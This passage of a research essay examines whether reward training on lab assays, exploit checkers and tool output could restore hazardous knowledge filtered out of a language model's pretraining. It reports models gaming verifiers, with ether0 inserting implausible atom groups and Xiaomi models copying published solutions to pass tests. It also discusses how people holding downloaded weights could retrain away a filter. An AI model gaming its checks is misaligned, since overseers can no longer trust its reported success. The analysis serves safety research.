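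Yuan and colleagues removed the shortcut by holding the measured gene fixed and checking whether a method could tell which knockdowns affect it. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no". The lookup table scored 0.954 on all questions together but exactly 0.500 within each gene, where it gives every knockdown the same score. The SUMMER approach, run with a newer language model, scored 0.485 within genes, and two specialised biological models scored 0.504 and 0.495. The data do contain a usable signal, because a method that compares the effects of related knockdowns reached 0.711 without any language model.

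Much of rbio1's improvement may therefore come from knowing which genes respond often. The verifier would still have supplied that information, but the amount is small. PerturbQA's training questions have about 500,000 labels, roughly one in seven of them "yes", so the labels hold at most 36 kilobytes of information. A table of response rates needs only one number for each of a few thousand genes per cell line. Rewards could easily convey that much, but a user could not learn from the table which knockdown produces a given effect.

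A newer experiment gives better evidence that rewards from biological data can teach something reusable. In *PertMind*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter model whether a drug would raise, lower or not change a gene's activity in a given cell line. The correct answers came from a public collection of about 100 million measured cells. On five cell lines it had not trained on, the model matched or slightly exceeded a system built on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger commercial model.

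Most of this did not obviously come from rewards. Before reward training, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own answers, keeping only those that agreed with the measurements and passed checks on their reasoning. This supervised stage brought the first substantial improvement, and rewards for correct answers added a modest one. The best version also received partial credit for predicting how groups of related genes would respond. The prompts also supplied knowledge, because they included measured results from other cell lines, sometimes for the same drug and gene.

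The reward-trained model was then tested on a task it had not been trained on, ranking 69 possible causes of an observed change in some cells. It performed nearly as well as a model built for that task and clearly better than both the original model and the supervised version. Memorised answers to the training questions could not have produced this gain.

Wu and colleagues think the rewards strengthened strategies the model already had, and point out that the original model's samples included right answers. This is weak evidence, because with three answer options, eight random guesses include the right one 96% of the time.

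Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026) also found transfer between tasks in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors*. They rewarded a language model for choosing related genes whose measured responses, when averaged, predicted the effect of an untested knockout (disabling a gene entirely). The model then improved on PerturbQA's yes/no questions, which it had not been trained on.

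The basic finding of rbio1, that scores derived from measurements can improve a language model's biological predictions, has so far held up. No one has yet run the within-gene test on rbio1, so it is unclear whether the model learned how particular genes affect each other.

### Chemistry rewards and the ether0 model

Chemistry problems usually have far more than two or three possible answers. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained a 24-billion-parameter model called ether0 on 640,730 problems, divided into 18 tasks and 375 subtasks. Every answer was a molecule or a reaction, written as text. About 16,000 of the problems were multiple choice, and for the rest the model had to write the answer itself.

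The reward functions checked different things and contained very different amounts of chemistry.

| Verifier | Example of a task | What the verifier contains |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Propose a molecule with a given formula | Rules for reading molecules and counting atoms |
| Learned scorer | Alter a molecule so that it dissolves better | Patterns in measured solubilities |
| Answer key | Predict a reaction's product, or pick the molecule with a given scent | Recorded experimental results |

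A program that counts atoms applies the same rule to every problem, so its rewards train a skill. An answer key for scents contains separate observations that the model would otherwise have to find in text. The learned scorers fall in between and can be unreliable. The team checked proposed reactions with the Molecular Transformer, a specialised model that predicts reaction products. It was right only 64.1% of the time on the team's own test of that task.

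Ether0 also learned to exploit flaws in the verifiers. Early versions of a check for plausible molecules used hand-written rules or learned scores, and the model passed them by inserting chemically unlikely groups of atoms. The researchers replaced them with a check that required every ring and small fragment of a proposed molecule to occur in known molecules. The new verifier was stricter and also more informative, because its rewards depended on a large catalogue of real structures.

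#### Supervised traces and rewards

Training for ether0 began with 14,021 worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning, and another model shortened it. The team kept examples with wrong answers because DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks. These examples taught ether0 to reason about molecules and to write its answers in the right form, but could not have taught it many correct answers.

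The researchers then used GRPO to train seven specialist models on separate groups of tasks. Accuracy was often very low at the start of this stage and improved significantly on every task. Next, they fine-tuned a single model on the original examples and 186,010 successful attempts from the specialists, then finished with another round of reward training on all tasks. The fine-tuning was supervised, but the successful attempts came from models trained by reward. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the verifiers and what the base model had learned in pretraining.

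Ether0 learned to predict reaction products from much less task-specific data than the Molecular Transformer, a specialised model. Ether0 reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 training problems, while the Molecular Transformer needed nearly 480,000 reactions to reach 64.1%. When the ether0 team retrained the Molecular Transformer from scratch on their own set of about 60,000, its accuracy never exceeded 30%. However, this comparison leaves out pretraining, during which ether0's base model had already read a great deal of chemistry. The Molecular Transformer had no such pretraining. In a blog post about the project, *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), the team explains that they expected a small amount of reward training to work because language models already hold so much latent chemical knowledge. A model whose pretraining data had no chemistry would lack that head start.

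#### A task that started at zero

According to the blog post, the model had no worked examples for one task and stayed at 0% accuracy on it for about 100 training steps. It then got a few answers right by chance and improved from there. The paper describes what appears to be the same run, in which the model had to propose a reaction that would produce a given molecule.

This is compatible with the rule that rewards can only reinforce what a model already does, because a model with a measured accuracy of zero may still pass very occasionally. The team's later specialist run on this task made 384 attempts per step, or 38,400 in 100 steps. If the early run was similar in size, a pass rate of one in tens of thousands could go unseen for many steps before the first success.

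The verifier accepted any reaction that used purchasable ingredients and that the Molecular Transformer predicted would give the right product, so many answers could pass. Each success also reinforced general habits that helped with other molecules. A missing fact such as Pellmere's step count has only one right answer, and guessing it correctly wouldn't reinforce habits that help with other facts.

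#### Molecules without names

The blog post also reports that ether0 struggles to recall common names of compounds and obscure classes of reaction. In one published example, the model worked out the structure of azaleatin, a natural compound, but didn't seem to have learned its name. It called the compound "quercetin-C", after a related molecule it had learned about.

This is consistent with the idea that rewards build skills more easily than they supply isolated facts. The evidence is indirect, because training did not reward the model for recalling common names. One task did use systematic chemical names, but these describe a molecule's structure, so the model could learn to translate them by rule. Still, hundreds of thousands of rewarded chemistry problems left gaps in the factual knowledge they didn't test.

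### Telling a rule from a list of answers

A model that improves after training on the lighthouse table might have memorised entries, learned which lamps are conspicuous, or worked out how height and distance determine what people can see. Its accuracy on the entries it practised can't show which of these happened.

Testing the model on randomly withheld entries rules out pure memorisation but not the shortcut, because the model has seen other entries for the same lighthouses. Withholding every entry for some lighthouses removes that clue, though the model may still know which villages have a good view. The strictest test uses new lighthouses and villages and states their heights and positions in the question, so only a model that has learned the rule can do well.

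Published tests differ in how strictly they separate training data from test data. In the largest *OwkinZero* set, no combination of gene and cancer type appears in both, but the same gene can appear with different cancers, so a response-rate shortcut could work. The set on drugs and biological pathways is stricter, because its training and test data share no drugs or cell lines and have only limited overlap in pathways. Bigaud and colleagues also found that models trained on one set usually improved on the others, which memorised answers can't explain. Some of that improvement could come from getting better at two-option questions in general.

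Random labels provide another control. If a coin flip decides every entry in the lighthouse table, there is no rule to find, so any accuracy above 50% on practised entries measures memorisation. *PertMind* ran a related check by shuffling the labels behind its partial credit. The model then did worse than after supervised training alone, so the real labels had contributed something beyond extra practice.

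Researchers can also examine a learned scorer's mistakes. The rbio1 team has both experimental results and the scoring network's predictions, so they could pick out the new questions on which the two disagree. If the trained model's answers to those questions match the network's predictions, it has learned the network's rule, including its errors. To match the experimental results instead, the model must have combined the rewards with its own biological knowledge.

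In a filtered model, memorised answers matter as well as learned rules. A model that had memorised 100,000 hazardous yes/no facts might score no better than chance on new questions, so a test that used only new questions would miss those facts. Developers would also need to test the facts the model had practised on, and to ask about them in open-ended form, because a model that has learned to answer "yes" to one particular question may not be able to use the fact anywhere else.

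## Laboratory assays and exploit checkers as sources of reward

The answer keys and learned scorers used to train rbio1 and ether0 held results that someone had already measured. A laboratory assay, which measures a property of a real sample, can provide a reward for finding something nobody has measured before. An exploit checker, a program that tests whether an attempt to break into software succeeded, can do the same, and filtering the pretraining text doesn't remove either source of reward.

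Suppose the keeper at Pellmere needs a blend of lamp oils that burns all night in damp air, and nobody has written down a recipe. The assay is to fill a lamp with the blend the model proposes and check whether it is still alight at dawn. The keeper has also lost the combination to the lamp-room door, and a program can enter each combination the model proposes and check whether the door opens. If there are 1,048,576 equally likely blends and the same number of equally likely combinations, the model needs about a million guesses for each, on average. Finding the combination takes 12 days at one guess per second, while finding the blend takes seven and a half years with 384 lamps burning every night.

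### How many trials a laboratory can run

Robots have made laboratory trials much faster. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a harmless fluorescent protein outside living cells, and the robots prepared them and measured how much protein each one made.

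In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures, or about 200 a day, and produced almost 150,000 data points. Each reaction had a volume of 20 microlitres, so at published prices its ingredients cost about three cents, not counting plates, instruments and staff. The reactions usually took 20 hours, and up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. People still had to prepare the ingredients and load the machines.

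Throughput varies enormously with the kind of experiment. *Infrastructure First*, a 2026 paper on automated science that collects figures from several fields, reports that one laboratory made just over two new materials a day, while another produced up to 6,048 thin films a day. A chemist working by hand rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day.

Some companies are building laboratories specifically to supply rewards. Periodic Labs and Radical AI plan to use physical experiments as the reward signal for reinforcement learning, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*. Both believe that the scientific literature contains too little good experimental data. Rishabh Agarwal of Periodic Labs lists high-throughput automated laboratories as a bottleneck for discovery in the slides for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement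 Learning* (2026).

Smith and colleagues say their laboratory's output is enough to support reinforcement learning. They didn't test this, since GPT-5 received the results as files to read and not as rewards. The experiment also doesn't show how much the results alone contributed, because the largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and a recent paper on the problem, and also improved two of the main ingredients.

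### When most passes are false

Assay results are sometimes wrong. A draught can blow out a lamp filled with a good blend, and a poor blend can last through a calm night. If 10% of good blends fail and 10% of poor blends pass, a pass/fail assay provides at most 0.53 bits per trial, the same limit as for the scorer that got one in ten entries wrong. It reaches that limit only if half of the blends are good.

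False passes matter more when real successes are rare. Suppose one blend in 1,000 burns all night. Every good blend passes the assay, but so do 1% of the bad ones. In 36,000 trials there would be about 36 real successes and 360 false ones, so only 9% of the passes would be real. The average information per trial would fall from 0.011 bits with an error-free assay to 0.007. If the assay failed 10% of good blends and passed 10% of bad ones, fewer than 1% of the passes would be real.

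False passes also produce misleading updates. A 1% false-pass rate would raise the share of GRPO groups of eight that contain a pass from 0.8% to 8.5%, and about nine in ten of those groups would reward only bad blends.

Training can still move in the right direction on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, considers the case where the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt was right or wrong. The group baseline then cancels the effect of false passes on average, and what remains is the normal training signal multiplied by

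J = 1 − (share of wrong attempts that pass) − (share of right attempts that fail)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that J also determines the direction of learning, with accuracy rising if J is positive and falling if it is negative. For the lamp assay with 1% false passes, J is 0.99. The false passes are spread over many bad blends, each of which will probably fail the next time the model proposes it, while a good blend passes every time.

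A laboratory may not be able to run the many trials needed for this average to emerge. Retesting all 396 passes would take far fewer, adding about 1% to the number of trials. If the errors are independent, about four false passes would remain alongside the 36 real ones, raising the share of real passes from 9% to 91%.

An assay, like a learned scorer, can make systematic errors, and retesting doesn't correct them. If the sensor registers a glowing wick as a flame, any blend that leaves the wick glowing will pass every time. A high J doesn't prevent this, because the error depends on which wrong blend the model proposes.

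People may need to check what the robots made even when a run succeeds. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Sisson (2026) in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. In 2023 its team reported dozens of new materials, but they later corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

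### What a measured amount adds

Many assays return a quantity, such as how long the lamp burned. In Smith and colleagues' early rounds, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40% of their average. After the team changed some ingredient solutions, the variation on a typical plate fell to 17%.

If the true differences between mixtures have a standard deviation of 50% of the average, then by the formula for noisy scores, cutting the noise from 40% to 17% raises the limit from 0.7 bits per measurement to 1.6. The laboratory tested four copies of each mixture, and averaging the four results would raise the limit to 2.6 bits per mixture. Using the same four wells for four different mixtures would give up to 6.5 bits in total, but each result would be less reliable.

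A numerical measurement can also guide the search, which matters more than the extra bits of information it provides. Suppose the lamp oil has five ingredients with 16 possible amounts each, and burning time improves whenever one of the amounts is right. If the noise is small, the keeper can test one ingredient at a time and needs at most 80 trials, as with the five notes of the foghorn, which would fit in a single night.

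Assays don't always give such partial credit. A small bug in code that GPT-5 wrote left every well on one of the laboratory's plates with only two ingredients, and none of the wells produced any protein. When several essential components are missing, adding one may leave the result at zero, so the model gets no signal that it is closer.

### Learning from a few hundred protein measurements

Two recent studies measured how well AI systems use assay results. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, simulated experiments using 36 published assays of how single changes to a protein affect properties such as its activity or stability. The system started with 96 measurements, roughly one plate, and requested 96 more in each of six rounds, for a total of 672. It could not see the results it hadn't requested.

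The language model Claude Opus 5 managed a small program that predicted the remaining measurements. After each round, the language model could change the program's settings and choose what to measure next. The researchers retrained the program on all the measurements collected so far, but never changed the language model's weights.

Claude received a detailed report on the program's errors in one version and a single accuracy score in another. The score was a transformed rank correlation, which is zero when the predicted order is unrelated to the true one. The program's scores in the two versions differed by 0.0006, and both rounded to 0.590. On a measure of how well it identified the best variants, the program scored 0.403 with the single number and 0.391 with the full report. The study found no sign that the detailed report helped, though it did not establish that the two kinds of feedback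 are equivalent.

This doesn't show that a single reward can teach as much as detailed results, because the reward only guided Claude's choice of settings, while the prediction program learned from every individual measurement in both versions. At 1.6 bits each, 672 measurements would hold about 1,100 bits, enough for 55 facts of 20 bits each.

Claude's contribution was also small. When it controlled both the settings and the choice of measurements, it had no detectable advantage over random changes, which scored 0.597. It did better when it changed only the settings and the measurements were chosen at random, scoring 0.647, compared with 0.603 when nobody changed the settings.

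### Learning from gene screens

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection of results from 1,389 past gene screens. A gene screen disables many genes separately and records which ones, called hits, change some property of the cells, such as their growth. In each of 20 screens held out for testing, a system chose 100 genes at a time for ten rounds and was told which were hits. Its score was the number of hits it found divided by the number expected from random choices.

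| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, without seeing results | 4.38 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, seeing results | 4.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, seeing results | 4.81 |
| AssayFormer, trained on past screens | 4.83 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro for three rounds, then AssayFormer | 5.67 |

Gemini kept 93% of its score when the researchers hid the results from it, so it relied mainly on what it had learned about genes during training. A model whose training data had no genetics would lose most of that advantage.

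AssayFormer is more worrying for filtering. This specialised model learned from the results of 1,349 past screens, and its only general language training was in a component that encodes each screen's description. It still matched the best language model, and its score kept rising as the researchers added more screens. Experimental results can therefore substitute for much of what language models learn from scientific text, at least for this task. However, AssayFormer got most of this information from supervised training on the recorded hits, which raised its score to 3.83 before any reward training. Reward training then raised it to 4.83.

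Edwards and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, in this way. Its score rose from 2.65 to 3.56 after it learned to imitate a stronger model, then to 3.69 after reward training with GRPO. Over both stages, the share of its hits that were essential genes, which cells generally need to survive, rose from 31% to 38%. The model may have partly learned which genes are often hits, like the lookup table that did well on rbio1's benchmark. Choosing the genes that had most often been hits in the past scored 2.87.

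Both studies mainly tested how well a system chooses experiments and uses results it can see. Neither tested whether a language model could state a result it had encountered only through a reward, so they don't show whether rewards can store such facts in a model's weights. Both also replayed old data, and Edwards and colleagues assumed the recorded hits contained no errors.

### Exploit checkers

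An exploit checker runs the target software and tests whether an attempt reached a defined goal state. It can detect success without containing a method for achieving it.

The Chinese company Xiaomi used such rewards to train its MiMo-V2.6 models. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a checker used for reward must be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap". Some earlier checkers rejected correct attempts or gave verdicts that depended on unrelated changes to the software. Language models acting as judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same attempt. Xiaomi replaced them with a fixed rule that always gives the same verdict on the same attempt and takes almost no computation.

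Each training update used about 25,000 attempts, of which about 1,000 (4%) were at security tasks. These tasks came from a collection of tens of thousands of software flaws that people had already confirmed. The checker therefore tested each of these attempts against a known flaw, and the model was rewarded for working out how to reach it.

An accurate checker can still reward the wrong behaviour. In Xiaomi's ordinary programming tasks, models sometimes passed the tests by finding a published solution instead of writing their own. The company had another AI agent search the training environments for such shortcuts, closed the ones it found, and repeated the process until it found no more. Auditing during the final run confirmed cheating in fewer than 2% of attempts.

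### Training on contained security puzzles

In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after training it on rewards of this kind. They generated thousands of self-contained puzzles, each with a hidden piece of text to recover, and let the model run code while it worked. The model earned 1 point for recovering the text and up to 0.8 more for steps such as running code without errors. Training took about 8,000 attempts on a single GPU.

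After training without hints, the model solved 88% of the test puzzles at least once in eight attempts, probably up from 35%. The paper gives the starting score as 35% in the introduction and 10% in the tables. The 10% appears to cover puzzles of every difficulty, while the paper describes the 88% as a result on easy ones. The model was also solving about 10% of puzzles per attempt when training began, so its score over eight attempts should have been higher than that.

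The model remained unreliable. It solved only 24% of the puzzles at least five times in eight attempts, up from 2%. On a more varied public set of 120 puzzles, this version improved by one percentage point, while two versions trained with hints improved by 11 points.

Much of the gain came from better use of tools. The share of attempts in which the model's code ran without errors rose from 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 of about 250 training steps. The share that solved the puzzle rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%.

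A separate multiple-choice test was meant to measure knowledge of the subject, but scores were too far below chance to show whether the model had learned any new facts. The untrained model gave at least one right answer in eight attempts on only 4% of the questions. Random guessing would do so on about two-thirds of them, even with eight options per question. After training, two of the three versions scored about the same as before and the third reached 19%.

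Training excluded the hardest puzzles because, in early experiments, the model solved them so rarely that it learned to get the smaller rewards for formatting and tool use instead.

### Which could restore more

| | Laboratory assay | Exploit checker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | About three cents for ingredients in Smith and colleagues' laboratory, plus plates, machines and staff | Computing time |
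| Delay | Usually 20 hours | Almost none once the attempt is finished |
| Noise | Typical variation of 17% between copies | Almost none with a fixed rule |
| Number of trials | About 200 mixtures a day | About 1,000 security attempts per update in *MiMo-V2.6* |
| Score | Often a measured amount | Usually pass or fail |

Exploit checkers could restore missing knowledge more readily than laboratory assays, mainly because they allow many more trials. The 36,000 mixtures that Smith and colleagues tested in six months would be enough for fewer than two of Xiaomi's training updates. At that rate of testing, a training run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take more than 70 years.

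If a model guesses a fact once in 1,000 attempts, a laboratory testing 200 mixtures a day would get a success about every five days. The puzzle-world models had an even chance of learning to switch tools with about 35 successful groups, and collecting 35 successes at this rate would take the laboratory almost six months. If the model guesses the fact once in a million attempts, the first success would take nearly 14 years on average, or about five and a half months in the laboratory that makes 6,048 films a day.

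Delay is a problem even for short runs. The laboratory could test 8,000 mixtures, as many attempts as Muzsai and colleagues used, in 40 days. But their training had about 250 updates, and waiting 20 hours for each would take seven months. Larger batches would reduce the waiting but give the model fewer chances to improve between attempts.

Anyone who pays for laboratory results would also undermine a filter faster by fine-tuning the model on them than by using them as rewards.

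Assays are a better source of reward than pass/fail checkers when near misses give better results than complete failures, as with the lamp oil. But experiments on hazardous subjects also require physical access to materials, equipment and people to load the machines, and a laboratory that runs experiments for customers can inspect the customers' designs and refuse to run them. A simulator avoids these limits, but a model can learn from it only what its makers put into it.

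Software is much easier to obtain than laboratory assays. Anyone can copy a public program and run thousands of attempts against it at once, though testing a private system requires a copy of it or access to the real one. A developer can make accidental relearning less likely by removing security tasks from its own reward training, as Moonshot did, but someone who has downloaded the weights could still add such tasks back.

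## Information that arrives through tool output instead of the reward

A filtered model with a web browser can search for the Pellmere lighthouse, open a visitors' guide and read that it has 212 steps, instead of guessing the number. Error messages and instrument readings can also supply information the model lacks. The reward is still a single number at the end of the episode, but the episode now includes text the model did not write, which may contain the missing fact.

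### Where the one-bit limit stops applying

The proof of the limit assumed that S, the direction of change that makes the episode's text more likely, carries no information about the reward function R. This assumption fails once the model has read the guide. It then writes 212 if the tower has 212 steps and 230 if it has 230, so S depends on the number in the answer key. The limit on the update G becomes

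I(G; R) ≤ I(S; R) + H(Adv)

With a pass/fail reward and a fixed baseline, the last term is still at most one bit. The term I(S; R), which used to be zero, can now be as large as the amount of information the tool output contains about the answer key. The update can also depend on facts that no reward checks. A 3,000-token web page holds about 3,000 bits, at the rate of about one bit per token that Thinking Machines gives for typical training text.

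The reward then only has to mark which episodes used the text well. Suppose five of eight attempts open the guide and answer 212, two open a page about another lighthouse, and one guesses wrong. GRPO gives each of the five successes an advantage of +0.77 and applies it to every token the model wrote. If one of them also named the tower's builder, the update makes that name more likely too, although the answer key doesn't contain it.

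Tool output can also remove the need for a million guesses. Suppose the program that checks the combination to the lamp-room door prints "too high" or "too low" after each try. The model can halve the range each time and open the door in about 20 tries, so it can succeed in nearly every episode that allows 20 tries. Without the messages, 20 tries would open the door in about one episode in 50,000.

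### What diagnostic readings add to a score

In *OPERA*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of feedback helps in optical experiments. Language models chose the steps of simulated experiments that shaped beams of light, measured surfaces with projected patterns, or analysed interference fringes. In one setup, the models received only a performance score after each step. In the other, they also received residuals, each measuring how far the result departed from one physical condition. For example, a residual might show that light was falling outside the intended region. The researchers judged real progress against a reference that the models never saw.

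Depending on the task, 23.6–39.0% of decisions made with the score alone raised the score without improving the experiment. With residuals as well, only 0.9–1.9% did. If a developer had used that score as a reward, a policy gradient would have reinforced the false improvements along with the real ones.

On 270 new problems, models given residuals reached the target and stayed there 75.8% of the time, compared with 33.9–60.1% for four other strategies. In one of those strategies, models received made-up readings with the same format and distribution as the real ones but unrelated to the experiment, so extra numbers alone don't explain the gain. In the surface-measurement task, residuals raised how often models chose the most useful available step from 2% to 34% of decisions.

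In their protein experiments, Zeng and Luo found no such benefit from a detailed report, but the prediction program already learned from each measurement.

Xu and colleagues never changed the language models' weights. The residuals helped because the models could see them while working, just as a supplied document helps a filtered model answer questions it would otherwise fail. To count as relearning, some of the improvement would have to remain after the tool is removed.

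### Why training systems mask tool output

Most systems that train models to use tools mask the tool output, so only the tokens the model generated count towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. *PiCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, masks retrieved passages this way. The model still reads them, but training doesn't teach it to reproduce them.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains that the model did not choose the tokens in tool output, so reinforcing or suppressing them is meaningless. Without a mask over those tokens, a policy gradient would update on a web page's text as if the model had written it. If an attempt opened the correct guide to Pellmere but then failed for another reason, the update would make the model less likely to produce the guide's true sentence about 212 steps.

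The mask therefore keeps the model from learning a page as if it were pretraining text, which is the most direct route into the weights. It doesn't cover what the model writes about the page. If the model writes that "the guide gives 212 steps", those are its own tokens, and a successful episode reinforces them. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but deliberately trains on the evidence that the model restates from them, so that the model learns to select and combine outside knowledge.

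Even so, the model may find a restated fact hard to recall without the page. Training raises the probability of "212" given the question and the guide, but a model that had relearned the fact would produce it from the question alone. With the guide in its context, the model may already give "212" a probability of 0.99. A policy gradient pushes less on a token as its probability approaches 1, so the push on "212" is about a hundredth of what it would be after a lucky unaided guess. The update acts more strongly on choices the model was unsure of, such as what to search for and which page to trust. Once every attempt in a group finds the guide and passes, the rewards produce no update.

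### A test with renamed functions

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Bench*, tested this with facts that could not have been in any model's training data. They took 268 functions from NumPy, a widely used programming library, and gave them nonsense names. The function that computes an average, for example, became "kocito". They trained models on 718 short programming tasks with the relevant documentation available, and tested them on new tasks without it. A program counted as correct only if it passed its tests and used the renamed functions.

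The tasks were easy for a model that had the names. Qwen3-8B solved 85.3% of the single-function tasks at least once in 64 attempts when the documentation was in its prompt, while the untrained model solved none without it.

In the first four versions of training below, the model could see the documentation while it wrote practice solutions. These versions differed in whether the documentation was still in the prompt when the training program updated the weights. The fifth version started with the model from the fourth and added ordinary reward training, during which the model never saw the documentation.

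| Training of Qwen3-8B | Documentation present during the update | Score without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (GRPO) | Yes | 0% |
| Rewards (GRPO) | No | 0% |
| Supervised | Yes | 0% |
| Supervised | No | 39.6% |
| Supervised, then rewards | No | 54.4% |

The two supervised versions used the same practice solutions, so the difference between them comes from the documentation. When the documentation was present, the model could copy each name without storing it. Removing the documentation made the names hard to predict, and training then stored many of them in the weights.

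Removing the documentation was not enough for reward training. To find out why, Yuan and colleagues built a version of reward training that closely resembled supervised learning and scored 51.0%, then restored the standard parts one at a time. The score fell to zero when they restored either clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, or GRPO's advantages, which penalise below-average attempts. They suggest that a new name needs a large increase in probability, which clipping prevents, and that penalties erase weak associations before they become established. They leave the exact mechanism open.

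This is good evidence that a model can use a document thousands of times during ordinary reward training without becoming able to recall its contents later. Some of that information may still have entered the weights. A test that requires a complete working program would miss a small rise in the probability of the right name, and O'Neill and colleagues found that a model can keep a measurable trace of a fact it can't give as an answer. The training set was also small, with fewer than three tasks per function on average.

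Rewards helped after supervised training had taught the model the function names, raising the score from 39.6% to 54.4%. In a sample of failed attempts, the share caused by calling nonexistent array features fell from 37% to 10%, because the model learned to use methods it was confident in. Errors in the function names did not fall significantly. The rewards improved how the model used knowledge it had already stored, as they did in the trivia experiments by Yang and colleagues.

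Other experiments suggest that a model can keep some of a tool's benefit when it isn't using the tool. After reward training with a search tool, the model in *MMSearch-R1* (2025) answered substantially more questions correctly without searching. The paper attributes this to better recall and reasoning. The model's training data wasn't filtered, so the model may have already known many of the answers.

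*Tool-to-Self* (2026) uses a better control. It compares two models that started from the same point and trained on the same questions about images, one with visual tools and one without. It then counts the questions that only the tool-trained model could answer after the tools were removed. The paper describes this carry-over as "real but limited and unstable". The tools mostly helped the model examine an image it already had, so what carried over may be a perceptual skill rather than new facts.

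A small carry-over could still matter over a long training run. If reading the guide made the model slightly more likely to answer 212 without searching, an attempt that skipped the search would sometimes pass, and the policy gradient could then reinforce unaided recall. No one appears to have measured how often this happens with facts that were filtered out of the training data.

### Training on the feedback itself

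Developers who want a model to remember what it finds can add a separate training signal. In *R1-Searcher++*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mask retrieved documents in the usual way, then have a second model use them to write solutions that don't call the search engine. They train the main model on the correct solutions. This is supervised training with the source removed, as in the successful version of *SE-Bench*. The finished model searched 42.9% less often than one trained by ordinary reward methods, but the researchers also gave a bonus to correct attempts that searched least, so that figure doesn't measure memorisation.

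A model can also learn to predict tool output directly. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained models that complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They used GRPO for the commands and added a second loss for the terminal's responses, such as file contents, error messages and test results. The second loss trains the model to predict each token of the response, as in pretraining. It doesn't depend on the reward, so the model also learns from failed attempts. In one setting, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, so without the second loss most of the text would have contributed very little to training.

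Adding the loss to GRPO roughly doubled the success rates of Qwen3-8B (from 2.70% to 5.17%) and Qwen3-14B (from 5.17% to 10.79%) on TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 terminal tasks. The gain was much smaller, from 7.64% to 7.87%, for a model already trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations. This suggests that models can learn some of the same things from demonstrations and terminal output.

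Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted terminal responses in transcripts from a stronger model. For Qwen3-8B, the added loss cut the average error per token from 0.29 to 0.07 on tasks similar to the training tasks, and from 0.46 to 0.32 on less familiar ones. GRPO alone barely changed the error, even though it improved the models' success rate. A model can therefore get better at using a terminal while learning little about what the terminal will print.

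In a further test, the team trained only on terminal responses, without rewards. At the best point in each run, success had risen by 3.8 to 10.0 percentage points on three sets of tasks and fallen by 3.9 on a fourth. Thinking Machines had suggested that this kind of learning might extract much more than one bit per episode. If the tool were a web browser, the added loss would train the model on every page it opened, so the model could learn what those pages contained even if that information had been filtered out of its pretraining text.

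The benefit doesn't depend on this design. *EnvRL* (2026) added losses that teach a model how its environment responds, which raised a small model's success rate in a simulated online shop from 56.8% to 67.0%. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) trained models on terminal output only in the supervised stage before reward training. After the same reward training, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of TerminalBench tasks per attempt, compared with 5.6% when the supervised stage had masked the output. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output did slightly worse on single attempts than one trained with it masked, but solved more tasks when given 16 tries.

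### Learning from written critiques

Feedback can also be a written explanation of what went wrong. If the model answers 180, a critic might reply that it left out the last flight of 32 steps. That reply contains everything the model needs to reach 212, so a critic that knows a filtered subject can supply missing facts as a document can.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ordinary reward training taught models to improve their second attempt after reading a critique, but did little for their first attempt. To improve first attempts, the researchers tested two methods, training the model to give its corrected answer when shown only the original question and training it to predict the critique. Both worked on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing.

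*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) uses feedback to assess each token of an attempt. The model writes a program and receives an error message. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in its attempt, this time with the error message in its context. Training moves the original probabilities towards the recalculated ones, so one message can provide a separate correction for every token. On a set of competitive programming problems, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

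The method can learn before the first success, which GRPO can't do with pass/fail rewards. It works only if the model understands the feedback, and a filtered model might not know what an error message about an unfamiliar subject implies. Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains in larger models, which are better at using information in the prompt.

More feedback doesn't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied the same method to writing fast code for graphics processors, where it scored 26.3% with detailed execution feedback and 30.4% without it. The paper suggests that written feedback may be redundant when the task already provides a finely graded score.

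### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

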